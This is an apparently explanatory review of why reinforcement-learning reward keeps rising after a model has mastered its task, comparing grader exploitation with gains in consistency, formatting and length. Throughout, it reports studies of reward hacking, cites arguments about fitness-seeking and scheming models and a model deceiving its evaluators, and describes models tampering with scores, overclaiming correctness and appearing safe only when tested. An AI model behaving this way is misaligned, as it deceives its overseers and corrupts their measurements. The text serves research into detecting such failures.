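# Reward gains after a task is mastered: consistency, entropy, length and format versus grader exploitation

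## What residual reward means once a task is mastered

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a procedure scores it, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, most heavily for mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a key or run code against tests. Researchers call this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. They usually track a run by plotting the average reward at each training step, and the average often keeps rising after the model has stopped improving on problems it did not train on.

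Researchers disagree about why reward keeps rising after a task is mastered. Some argue that the gains come mainly from exploiting the scoring procedure, and that they push models towards reward-seeking, which means choosing behaviour according to what the model believes its grader rewards. Others argue that much of the gain has more ordinary causes, such as more consistent success on problems the model could already solve, narrower output distributions, changes in response length and cleaner formatting. The reward curve alone cannot show which explanation is right.

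### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt. Most of the relevant experiments train it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks into four steps.

1. The policy receives a prompt, say a maths problem, and samples a group of responses to it, often eight. Each response is a rollout.
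2. A grader gives each rollout a reward. Where the grader works by rule, by matching an answer or running tests, it is a verifier, and the reward is normally 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The algorithm turns rewards into advantages by comparing each rollout with its group: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. The update raises the probability of rollouts with positive advantage and lowers that of the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

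If six of eight rollouts pass, the group mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of about +0.58 and each failing one about −1.73. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two further terms that many implementations add. The KL term penalizes the policy for drifting from a frozen reference model, and the entropy term encourages varied output.

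Correctness affects this loop only through the grader. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, concludes that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong responses. An exploit is a response that the grader accepts even though it does not do the intended task, and reward hacking is producing such responses.

The literature often uses two measures of success: pass@1, the chance that a single sample is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. For a problem that the policy solves with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. If training raises p from 0.5 to 0.95, pass@1 nearly doubles, but pass@8 barely changes because it was already 0.996. The policy has become more reliable at something it could already do. With a pass/fail grader, mean training reward is pass@1 on the training prompts,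 as judged by that grader.

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are (a token is a word or a piece of one). With natural logarithms, an even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split has 0.06. Training logs usually report the average over all positions in the rollouts. This average doesn't measure correctness, so a policy with low entropy may be right or wrong.

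### Two saturation points

Saturation is the point after which a particular measure stops rising appreciably, so the term is only clear when the measure is named. For training reward, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the first step at which mean training reward reaches 99% of its maximum over the run. The search for this step excludes the last 50 steps to avoid boundary effects. Because the threshold depends on the run's own maximum, a reward that levels off at 0.6 counts as saturated just as one that levels off at 1.0 does. Stopping a run early lowers its maximum, so its saturation step comes sooner.

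A residual gain is a rise in training reward after held-out accuracy, meaning correctness on problems not used in training, has saturated. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for 20 passes over a training set, with eight rollouts per problem. For the first five passes, training success and held-out pass@1 rose together. Over the remaining fifteen, training success rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, a residual gain of more than eight points, while held-out pass@1 stayed at about 72%.

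The order can also be the reverse. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single maths problem, training accuracy levelled off before step 100, yet the average score on six benchmarks rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With 1,209 training problems the same model stopped improving on the benchmarks after about step 1,000, and its training accuracy had still not saturated at step 2,000. Only the second run has a residual gain in the sense used here. (Rahman and colleagues use the similar phrase "post-saturation residual" for the opposite quantity, the benchmark improvement that arrives after training reward has saturated.)

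The held-out plateau is harder to locate than the reward plateau. Chen and colleagues measured theirs on MATH-500, which has 500 problems. With one answer per problem and 72% accuracy, the standard error is about two percentage points, while 1% of the maximum is only 0.7 points. Noise would therefore mostly determine where a strict 99% rule places the plateau, so an evaluator needs more problems, several samples per problem, or a looser threshold. The size of the residual gain depends on where the evaluator places the end of held-out improvement.

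### The accounting

Let c be the share of the policy's responses that are truly correct, a the share of correct responses that the grader accepts, and f the share of incorrect responses that it accepts. With a pass/fail reward, the mean is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·f

The left-hand term counts accepted correct responses and the right-hand term counts accepted incorrect ones. Rad and colleagues arrive at the same expression, with f as the false-positive rate and 1 − a as the false-negative rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the equivalent statement for a single response. The expression can be rearranged as R = f + (a − f)·c, so when a and f are fixed, reward is linear in true correctness, c, with slope a − f.

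Each explanation of a late gain works through c, a or f. Greater consistency raises c, as when a policy that solved a problem in six of eight rollouts now solves it in all eight. Better formatting raises a, because checkers reject many right answers that they cannot parse. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. Completion also raises a, if a response that was on its way to the right answer when it hit the length limit is counted as correct but rejected. That convention is debatable, though it agrees with the survey's remark that penalizing cut-off responses acts as noise in the reward. Exploits raise f. Lower entropy, meaning a narrower output distribution, can change reward only by changing c, a or f.

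Real graders differ considerably in a and f. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a = 0.896 and f = 0. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a = 0.838 and f = 0.336. The slope is about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the language model, so a ten-point improvement in true correctness would raise reward by about nine points under the checker and five under the language model.

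The numbers in the table below are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. The policy starts with c = 0.90, a = 0.97 and f = 0.05, and mean reward then rises from about 0.88 to about 0.90. The last column shows the percentage of accepted responses that are wrong.

| What changed | c | a | f | R | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.878 | 0.6% |
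| More consistent success | 0.925 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.901 | 0.4% |
| Better format or completion | 0.90 | 0.995 | 0.05 | 0.901 | 0.6% |
| Exploits in place of failures | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.901 | 3.1% |
| Exploits in place of correct answers | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.901 | 8.5% |

The same reward curve fits every row. By the 99% rule, reward would saturate at about 0.892, so most of the climb happens before then, while an engineer watching the curve would say that training is still working.

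If exploits replace only failures, true correctness stays the same and the harm is in what the policy is learning to do. Correctness drops by five points while reward rises by two when exploits replace correct answers instead. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives a condition for this, assuming a fixed grader that accepts every correct response. Let p be the share of responses the grader accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. When reward is rising, correctness falls if p times the rate of increase of q exceeds (1 − q) times the rate of increase of p. The shift towards wrong answers among accepted responses then removes more correct answers than the growth in acceptance adds.

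### What the letters leave out

The f in the formula is an average over the wrong responses the policy currently produces, so it can change even when the grader's code does not. Cai and colleagues assume constant error rates to derive their corrections, and they note that this assumption fails when a phrase in the response makes acceptance more likely. A policy can learn to produce such a phrase. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which a policy cannot learn to trigger, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the response. For one verifier that worked without a reference answer, they report that the share of wrong responses it caught fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model generating the responses grew stronger, which means f rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

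A rise in f does not necessarily mean more exploits. At the starting point in the table, 10% of responses are wrong, with 9.5% rejected and 0.5% accepted. If training removes nearly all the errors that the grader catches, leaving 0.5% of responses wrong and rejected and 0.5% wrong and accepted, f rises from 0.05 to 0.50 with no additional exploit. The quantity to track is therefore (1 − c)·f, the share of all responses that are accepted errors, which stays at 0.5% in this example.

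A wrong program that earns reward is also not proof of gaming. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model twice on the same 250 Python tasks, once graded by the tasks' original tests (about three per task) and once by roughly a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but the two models finished only 0.20 points apart on held-out tasks scored by the larger suite. Zhang then audited all 2,821 programs that had earned reward from the original tests and failed the extra ones. Just under half were wrong, and these looked like honest attempts with bugs. The others failed for reasons such as defective extra tests or time limits. Part of the 8.37-point gap therefore comes from the strict suite rejecting acceptable code, which lowers a, and the rest from the lenient suite passing bad code, which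 raises f.

The proportion of such programs among the rewarded ones stayed flat over the 400 training steps. A leaky grader with a steady f raises the whole reward curve but does not contribute to its late rise, so attributing a residual gain to grader mistakes requires showing that the accepted errors grew. Zhang used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short runs, and does not claim that the findings hold for larger models or longer training.

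In the formula, c refers to training prompts, while held-out accuracy is measured on other prompts. A policy can become more reliable on the problems it has practised for fifteen passes without improving on new ones, which is how Chen and colleagues interpret their own result. So when reward rises and held-out accuracy stays flat, c may still have risen. Held-out accuracy can also mislead if the same faulty grader scores the held-out problems, because an exploit that works on new prompts will then raise both reward and held-out accuracy. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) guards against this by tracking both the reward from the imperfect verifier that the policy trains against and an oracle reward that reflects true performance.

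More detailed logging alone does not remove the ambiguity. Moya and colleagues consider a record of every prompt, response, reward, probability and gradient in a run, and compare a world in which all accepted responses are correct with one in which some are exploits. The record has the same distribution in both worlds because true correctness never enters the training loop, so a monitor that uses only the record cannot tell them apart. Such a monitor also cannot guarantee the right label for a particular accepted response, even if exploits are known to exist.

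This result concerns guarantees that hold across every possible assignment of correctness. An engineer who reads the rollouts and sees a program that quits before its tests run still learns something, because she already knows that such a program solves nothing. Separating the rows of the table requires outside judgement like hers, whether from a person, a stricter test suite or a better grader.

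### Why the type of grader matters

A pass/fail reward cannot exceed 1, and the room left beneath that ceiling splits into two parts:

1 − R = c·(1 − a) + (1 − c)·(1 − f)

At the starting point in the table, reward can rise by at most 12.2 points. Correct responses that the grader rejects account for 2.7 of these points, which is the most that formatting and completion could add. The other 9.5 points come from wrong responses that the grader rejects. The policy can gain reward on these by answering correctly or by getting wrong answers accepted. Formatting alone therefore could not explain a late gain of five points in such a run.

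The ceiling also applies to each prompt. If all eight rollouts pass, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a group reward-saturated. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated 190 maths problems that a small model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts, and found that the KL term dominated the update on these problems. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, reports that the number of prompts whose rollouts all pass keeps increasing during training. The system discards these prompts and samples more until the batch is full.

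The number of zero-advantage groups is a poor measure of mastery, because groups in which every rollout fails also have zero advantage. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that the zero-variance ratio in a GRPO run on maths problems rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late, but this ratio combines all-correct and all-wrong groups. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) counts them separately. Over the first 200 steps, 61.48% of groups were all wrong and only 4.75% all correct for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and the balance shifted towards all-correct groups in larger models.

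A policy can keep learning from a prompt that looks mastered. If it passes a problem 95% of the time, all eight rollouts pass in about two-thirds of groups, and at least one fails in the rest. When exactly one fails, its advantage is about −2.65, against +0.38 for each of the seven that pass. Late in training, much of the pressure on nearly mastered prompts therefore falls on rare failures. The update favours consistency if the failure was a slip in reasoning, and formatting if it was a right answer in a form the checker could not read. Any passing rollouts that are exploits receive the same +0.38 as the legitimate ones. If all eight rollouts pass by exploit, the advantage is again zero and reward exerts no pressure to give the exploit up.

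A learned reward model, by contrast, is a neural network, usually trained on human preferences between pairs of responses, that returns a score with no fixed maximum. It can give eight correct answers to one prompt eight different scores. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. If four rollouts score 5.00 and four score 5.01, their advantages are −1 and +1. Yang and colleagues used this property deliberately, adding a reward-model score to the pass/fail reward on maths problems where all eight rollouts were already correct. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the average over eight benchmarks was 40.24, against 38.74 with the pass/fail reward alone. When they instead added a judge's score for the diversity of the solutions, the average fell to 35.11. Scoring correct answers differently gives the policy something to learn, but whether it is worth learning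 depends on what the score measures.

Rubrics also allow partial credit, since a judging model scores a response criterion by criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats rising reward under rubrics as partly real improvement and partly growing exploitation of the judge's errors. With a weak judge, reward rose sharply, while the score from a reference panel of stronger judges improved much less and then levelled off.

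With an uncapped score, the formula uses the mean score of correct responses instead of the share of them accepted, and the mean score of incorrect responses instead of the share of those accepted. Neither mean has an upper limit, so even a policy that answers every prompt correctly can keep gaining reward by adopting a style, length or tone that the reward model happens to score highly. Under a pass/fail grader, the same policy could gain only on correct answers that the grader still rejects.

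## The case that late gains come from exploiting the grader

Researchers who expect exploitation to dominate late in training argue that the mix of real improvement and exploitation changes as a policy approaches mastery of its task. Their argument combines research on grader errors with research on the motives that training might give AI systems.

### The headroom argument

Honest headroom is the reward a policy could still gain by doing the intended task better. The argument has four steps, and each depends on its own premise.

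1. Honest headroom shrinks as the policy learns. If the policy already solves a problem in 95% of attempts, better problem-solving can add at most five points of reward on that problem. The premise is that true correctness on the training prompts is close to its limit.
2. Grader errors remain. A test suite that misses a class of bugs at step 100 still misses it at step 1,000. This assumes that nobody repairs the grader during the run, and that some of its errors favour wrong responses. The rule-based maths checker that accepted no wrong answers on MATH-500 would give a policy nothing to exploit.
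3. Updates reinforce whatever scores. Within a group of rollouts, an accepted exploit receives the same advantage as an accepted correct answer. The policy must produce the exploit at least occasionally, though, and in a group where another rollout fails, or the update has nothing to reinforce.
4. Exploits therefore supply a growing share of the remaining gain. This follows only if the gains from exploits shrink more slowly than the honest gains do.

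Exploits can account for a growing share of reward gains even if the policy learns them at a constant rate. Suppose that honest improvement adds 8 points of reward in the first hundred training steps, then 4, 2 and 1 points in the next three sets of a hundred, while exploits add half a point in each set. The exploits' share of the gain rises from 6% to 11%, then 20%, then 33%.

Moya and colleagues work out when reinforcement shifts accepted responses towards exploits. They model training as gradient flow, an idealization in which the policy's parameters move continuously in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. As before, p is the share of responses that the grader accepts, and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct responses, exploits and rejected responses. Each gradient points in the direction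 that raises the probability of its group fastest. The log-odds of an exploit against a correct response then change at the rate

p(1 − p) · [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The right-hand term in the brackets is what they call hack bias. It is never negative, and it grows with q because exploits contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses. The left-hand term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the direction that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct ones. A coding policy might show positive leakage if learning to satisfy tests raised the probability of hard-coded outputs faster than that of working programs. Growth in q can then lead to further growth, since a larger q increases hack bias. The result holds only at a given moment in training, because the gradients change with the policy.

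### Selection for whatever earns reward

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, apply similar reasoning to whatever inside the model produces its responses. Their behavioral selection model treats training as selecting among cognitive patterns, which are roughly habits of thought that drive some of the model's actions. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, focuses on which patterns most cause their own selection through the actions they drive during training. When an update reinforces a rewarded action, it also strengthens the pattern behind it, which can be a habit of checking one's algebra or a habit of guessing what the tests cover.

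The post describes three patterns that could do well under such selection. Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want a close cause of selection, such as reward. Schemers want to be selected to gain power for some other long-term goal. Kludges are bundles of narrower drives, such as hard-coding test cases and flattering the user, that together score well in training. The best-adapted version of each would behave almost identically during training, including by exploiting the grader wherever that raised their scores. Their behavior would differ in deployment, where a competent reward-seeker might find new ways to raise its score and a habit of hard-coding tests probably would not.

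Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* that fitness-seeking is plausible because it is a single goal that applies in every training environment, so many different updates can reinforce it. A schemer also has a single goal, but it has to work out each time that scoring well serves that goal. Training never requires this extra reasoning, so the reasoning might atrophy. Reward-seeking is one kind of fitness-seeking. One fitness-seeker might want high reward on the current episode, while another might want the return on its current action (the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it). These two behave alike when the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is standard for language models. A third kind wants influence over the deployed model and would give up reward to get it.

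Mallen does not count rote habits such as hard-coding as fitness-seeking. So evidence that a policy made its late gains by exploiting the grader does not show whether the policy has come to pursue reward.

Combined with the headroom argument, the selection model suggests that late training selects for attention to grading, even if early training selected mostly for skill. The selection model alone does not predict this timing. While a policy is still learning a task, patterns that help solve it earn much more reward than patterns that don't. Once several patterns all solve the task, the remaining differences in reward depend increasingly on how well each one suits the grader.

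Mallen considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, and the follow-up post acknowledges that its model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the dominant cause of an AI system's motives. In Redwood Research's later essay *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, he points to current systems that hard-code test cases, train on test sets and play down problems in their work. He describes this misalignment as still somewhat incoherent, and he expects much of the risk to come from systems that only partly seek fitness. These behaviours fit his account, but a kludge would also produce them.

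Ajeya Cotra made an earlier version of this case in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). She imagines a company that uses human feedback to train a very capable model, Alex, on many kinds of task. Alex understands how its evaluators judge its work, and the evaluators make systematic mistakes, so misleading them sometimes earns more reward than honesty. This favours a strategy Cotra calls "playing the training game", in which Alex makes its behaviour look as good as possible to its evaluators and disregards their intent whenever the two conflict.

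Her reasoning resembles the headroom argument. A model that plays the training game can earn everything that honest work earns, plus whatever the evaluators' mistakes allow. Honesty could at best tie, and only if the training data contained no situation in which the model could realize that deceit would earn more reward. Better evaluators would not necessarily solve the problem, because the model could look for the mistakes they still make. Cotra considers the reply that training might favour honest strategies anyway, perhaps because they are simpler, but she finds the versions she has heard unconvincing.

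The essay is a thought experiment that assumes companies race to build the most powerful models they can, human feedback on diverse tasks is enough to produce models that advance science autonomously, and the companies take only basic safety measures. Cotra adopts the first and third assumptions as a starting point for analysis and does not claim that they are true. She explains why exploiting the grader could earn more reward, but does not estimate how much more it would earn in a real training run.

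### Reward that rises while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy keeps optimizing an imperfect grader. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, and used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. As the proxy score rose, they tracked the gold score.

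The gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For reinforcement learning, the change in gold score fitted

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

and for best-of-n sampling it fitted R(d) = d(α − βd). In both formulas α governs the early improvement and β governs how strongly further optimization erodes it. Under the reinforcement-learning formula the peak lies at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gold score is back where it started at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Beyond the peak, the policy gains proxy reward while its true quality declines, so exploitation accounts for more than the whole of the late gain.

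The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they could hold α constant across proxy sizes while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked higher and later with larger proxies. Policy size mattered less than they expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

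Their explanation separates two kinds of error. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, optimization partly selects outputs whose noise happens to be high. True quality then rises less than the proxy score, but under their assumptions about the noise it never falls. They attribute the fall in true quality mainly to the policy producing outputs unlike the proxy's training data, where the proxy tracks quality less closely. An example is a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher and still does so when extra length no longer improves them.

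The study used GPT-3-era models and a single environment, and the gold model was only a stand-in for people. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy, and they advised caution in extending the curves to stronger policies. Their result does not apply directly to pass/fail graders, because it concerns a score with no upper limit.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar curves for methods that train a policy on preference data without fitting a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as that formula, so the general shape of the curve has better support than the exact equation.

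Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far the peak moves when the proxy is trained on more data. They derive that, with M preference comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Beyond a budget of about log M, further optimization brings no more true gain and risks over-optimization. They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted form fitted the results closely. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. Postponing over-optimization therefore takes far more data. Their experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled responses, and they leave policy training to future work.

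Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) did train policies in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, and they replaced the gold model with an exact calculation. In their task, a rule-based access-control program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter model must state the decision and cite the features responsible for it. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could compute which features mattered in each case. They trained the model for 150 steps against deliberately flawed graders and also scored every rollout with the exact measure.

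One flawed grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalize irrelevant extra features, and the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, it cited eight features when three were enough. The flawed grader's score ended at 0.940 on held-out cases, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score raised the true score to an average of 0.871. Word counts stayed unremarkable throughout, so a chart of response length would not have revealed the padding. In all ten replication runs, training with the flawed grader led to a lower true score than training with exact grading, by more than two standard errors in seven runs, but the size of the damage did not replicate.

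### Exploits that performance curves miss

A developer who measures quality independently can notice when true quality falls, but some exploits spread without any such fall. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested language models in four "vulnerability games", which are training environments with built-in loopholes that nobody instructs the model to use. The paper reports that models often discovered the loopholes and exploited them to raise their reward.

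The four loopholes concern context-conditional compliance, self-evaluation, proxy metrics and reward tampering. In the compliance game, the model could learn to appear safe only in situations that resembled a test. When the model evaluated its own work, it could overstate the correctness of its answers. When an automatic metric was used as a proxy for quality, the model could copy text to raise its score. In the tampering game, the model could manipulate an exposed score field.

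While these shortcuts became more common, standard measures of task performance sometimes held steady or even improved. This can happen because an exploit that replaces a failed attempt doesn't lower accuracy. A policy can also overclaim without changing its answer, or get better at a task in the same updates that teach it to tamper with the score. A developer who watched only reward and accuracy would then think the run was healthy. If accuracy were flat, she could easily mistake the rise in reward for greater consistency.

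Some exploits also transferred to other tasks, though in what the paper calls structured but limited ways. Student models learned exploits from a capable teacher through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning persisted more strongly than those learned by imitation.

*Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs*, a workshop abstract with closely similar wording, makes bolder claims. It describes five games, says that models "consistently" learned the exploits at the expense of correctness or safety, and calls those exploits generalizable skills. The conference paper makes weaker claims about how often models learn the exploits and how well the exploits transfer, and it no longer presents lost correctness as the usual result. Exploits that don't reduce correctness are harder to detect,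 since a developer can't count on a drop in performance. Both sets of games contain loopholes by design, so they show what models can learn when an exploit is available, but not how often ordinary training environments contain one.

A similar pattern appears in robotics. *CriticHack* (2026) examines policies that learn from visual reward models, which score a robot's behaviour from images or video. It describes runs in which task success rises but one kind of failure also increases, with both measured from the simulator's state, not from the reward. Tests for over-optimization usually look for a decline in a held-out score, so they would miss this increase in failures.

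### How much of the remainder exploits take

The weakest step in the headroom argument is from a shrinking honest margin to a growing share for exploits, because the shrinking margin doesn't determine what happens to exploit gains. In the earlier example, exploits reached 33% of the gain because they kept adding half a point while honest gains kept halving. If exploit gains had halved too, their share would have stayed at 6%. If the policy had abandoned exploits as it learned to solve the problems properly, their share would have fallen.

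The equation from Moya and colleagues allows for all three, because leakage can be negative and can outweigh hack bias. For example, a policy might choose among one correct response, one exploit and one rejected response, using a softmax over a separately adjustable score for each. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the exploit becomes more likely relative to the correct response only if it already makes up more than half of accepted responses. A rare exploit becomes relatively less likely, even though the grader rewards it fully. Language models share parameters across responses, so this toy case can't be used to forecast a real run, but it shows that rewarding exploits and correct answers equally need not favour exploits.

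Grader errors also do little to show whether late gains come from exploitation, because their effect depends on which behaviours they favour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that always equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking of responses is correct, so using the proxy to select the best of many samples does no systematic harm. Arunkumar and colleagues found similar cases in training. Training with a grader that could not tell certain related features apart still raised the true score from 0.731 to 0.844 in one run and 0.806 in another, and using a language model as judge also did no harm. A grader that checked only the allow-or-block decision, and not the reasons for it, gave full marks almost immediately. This left little reward to gain by any means, and 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal.

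The policy may also have more room for legitimate improvement than a plateau in held-out accuracy suggests. In the run by Chen and colleagues, the policy was still failing about 23% of its training rollouts at the end, long after held-out accuracy had levelled off, so it could still become much more reliable on problems it had practised. Nor does exploitation necessarily grow when a grader accepts some wrong answers. In Zhang's coding experiment, the share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat.

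## The case that late gains come from more consistent success

A policy that solves a problem in seven attempts out of ten can earn more reward by solving it in nine, without exploiting the grader. On this account, reinforcement learning mostly increases how often the model gives correct responses it could already produce, an effect researchers call sharpening, and late training continues this process on problems the model has nearly mastered.

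### Sharpening with a grader's reward

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) originally defined sharpening, in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, for a model with no outside grader. They asked how a model can improve by training on its own judgements when this cannot add information that it lacks. They started from the observation that language models often judge responses better than they produce them. A self-reward is any score that comes from the base model alone, such as the log-probability it gives to a whole response. Sharpening is any process that tilts the model towards responses with a higher self-reward. This helps only where the responses the model is more confident in are also more likely to be correct. That was often the case in their experiments, since picking the most probable of 50 sampled responses often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every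 step.

In reward training the score comes from a grader instead, and the word now commonly covers any shift of probability towards responses the model could already produce. The same mathematics applies to both cases. Consider a single prompt, and suppose that training maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

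E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define a distribution π* that gives each response y the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*. Huang and colleagues state this solution for self-rewards, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) states it for task rewards.

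With a pass/fail reward, exp(r/β) equals exp(1/β) for an accepted response and 1 for a rejected one. Training therefore multiplies the odds of acceptance (the ratio of accepted to rejected probability) by exp(1/β). Suppose this factor is 20 (β of about 0.33) and the policy starts with 60% correct responses, 2% exploits and 38% rejected responses.

| Response | Before | Weight after multiplying | After |
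|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 12.00 | 93.9% |
| Exploit | 2% | 0.40 | 3.1% |
| Rejected | 38% | 0.38 | 3.0% |

Mean reward rises from 0.62 to 0.97, a gain of 35 points. About 33.9 of those points come from correct responses and about 1.1 from exploits, so greater consistency accounts for roughly 97% of the gain.

Sharpening also makes exploits more common. It multiplies their probability by the same factor as that of correct responses, about 1.56 after the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. An engineer who counted exploits before and after would find 56% more of them and might wrongly conclude that they explained the rise in reward.

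However, exploits remain 3.2% of accepted responses. Even if the factor of 20 grew without limit, the policy would end at 96.8% correct responses and 3.2% exploits. Under the headroom argument, exploits should supply a growing share of the gain, but sharpening alone can't produce that on a single prompt. Something else has to favour exploits over correct answers, such as the positive leakage that Moya and colleagues describe. On a prompt where exploits already outnumber correct answers, though, the same multiplication yields mostly exploits.

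Real training departs from this formula in two ways. First, the penalty is often tiny or absent. Wang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, which under the formula would put almost all probability on accepted responses. Chen and colleagues used zero. With no penalty, every policy that produces only accepted responses maximizes the reward, whatever its mix of correct answers and exploits. Second, runs end long before they reach such an optimum, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of training than to its endpoint.

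The formula also assumes that every possible response contributes to the update, but training uses only a few rollouts. In *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) group the responses to a prompt into modes, each a distinct way of solving it or getting it wrong. With unlimited samples, no correct mode loses probability, which they call moderate sharpening. With a group of G rollouts, the update's target multiplies the weight of each mode by exp(N·A/(βG)), where N is the number of times the mode appeared and A is its advantage. A mode that did not appear has N = 0, so its weight stays the same, and its probability falls if the total weight of the other modes grows. They prove that this happens whenever the least likely correct mode in the group is more probable than the most likely incorrect one, which tends to be true when the policy already does well on the prompt.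 They call it over-sharpening when any correct mode loses probability.

The same reasoning applies to exploits, since the grader treats them as correct. An exploit with a probability of 2% appears in only about 15% of groups of eight. The update reinforces it when it appears, but in many of the other groups it loses probability along with unsampled correct solutions. Finite sampling therefore tends to favour whichever accepted response is already common, which is reassuring if that response is correct and the exploit is rare, but worrying if the exploit is already the usual way to pass.

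### Why updates continue near mastery

Under GRPO, a single failure in a group is enough to produce an update, so sharpening can continue after the policy already solves a problem most of the time. If a share p of the group passes, each pass has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)).

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Sum of positive advantages |
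|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

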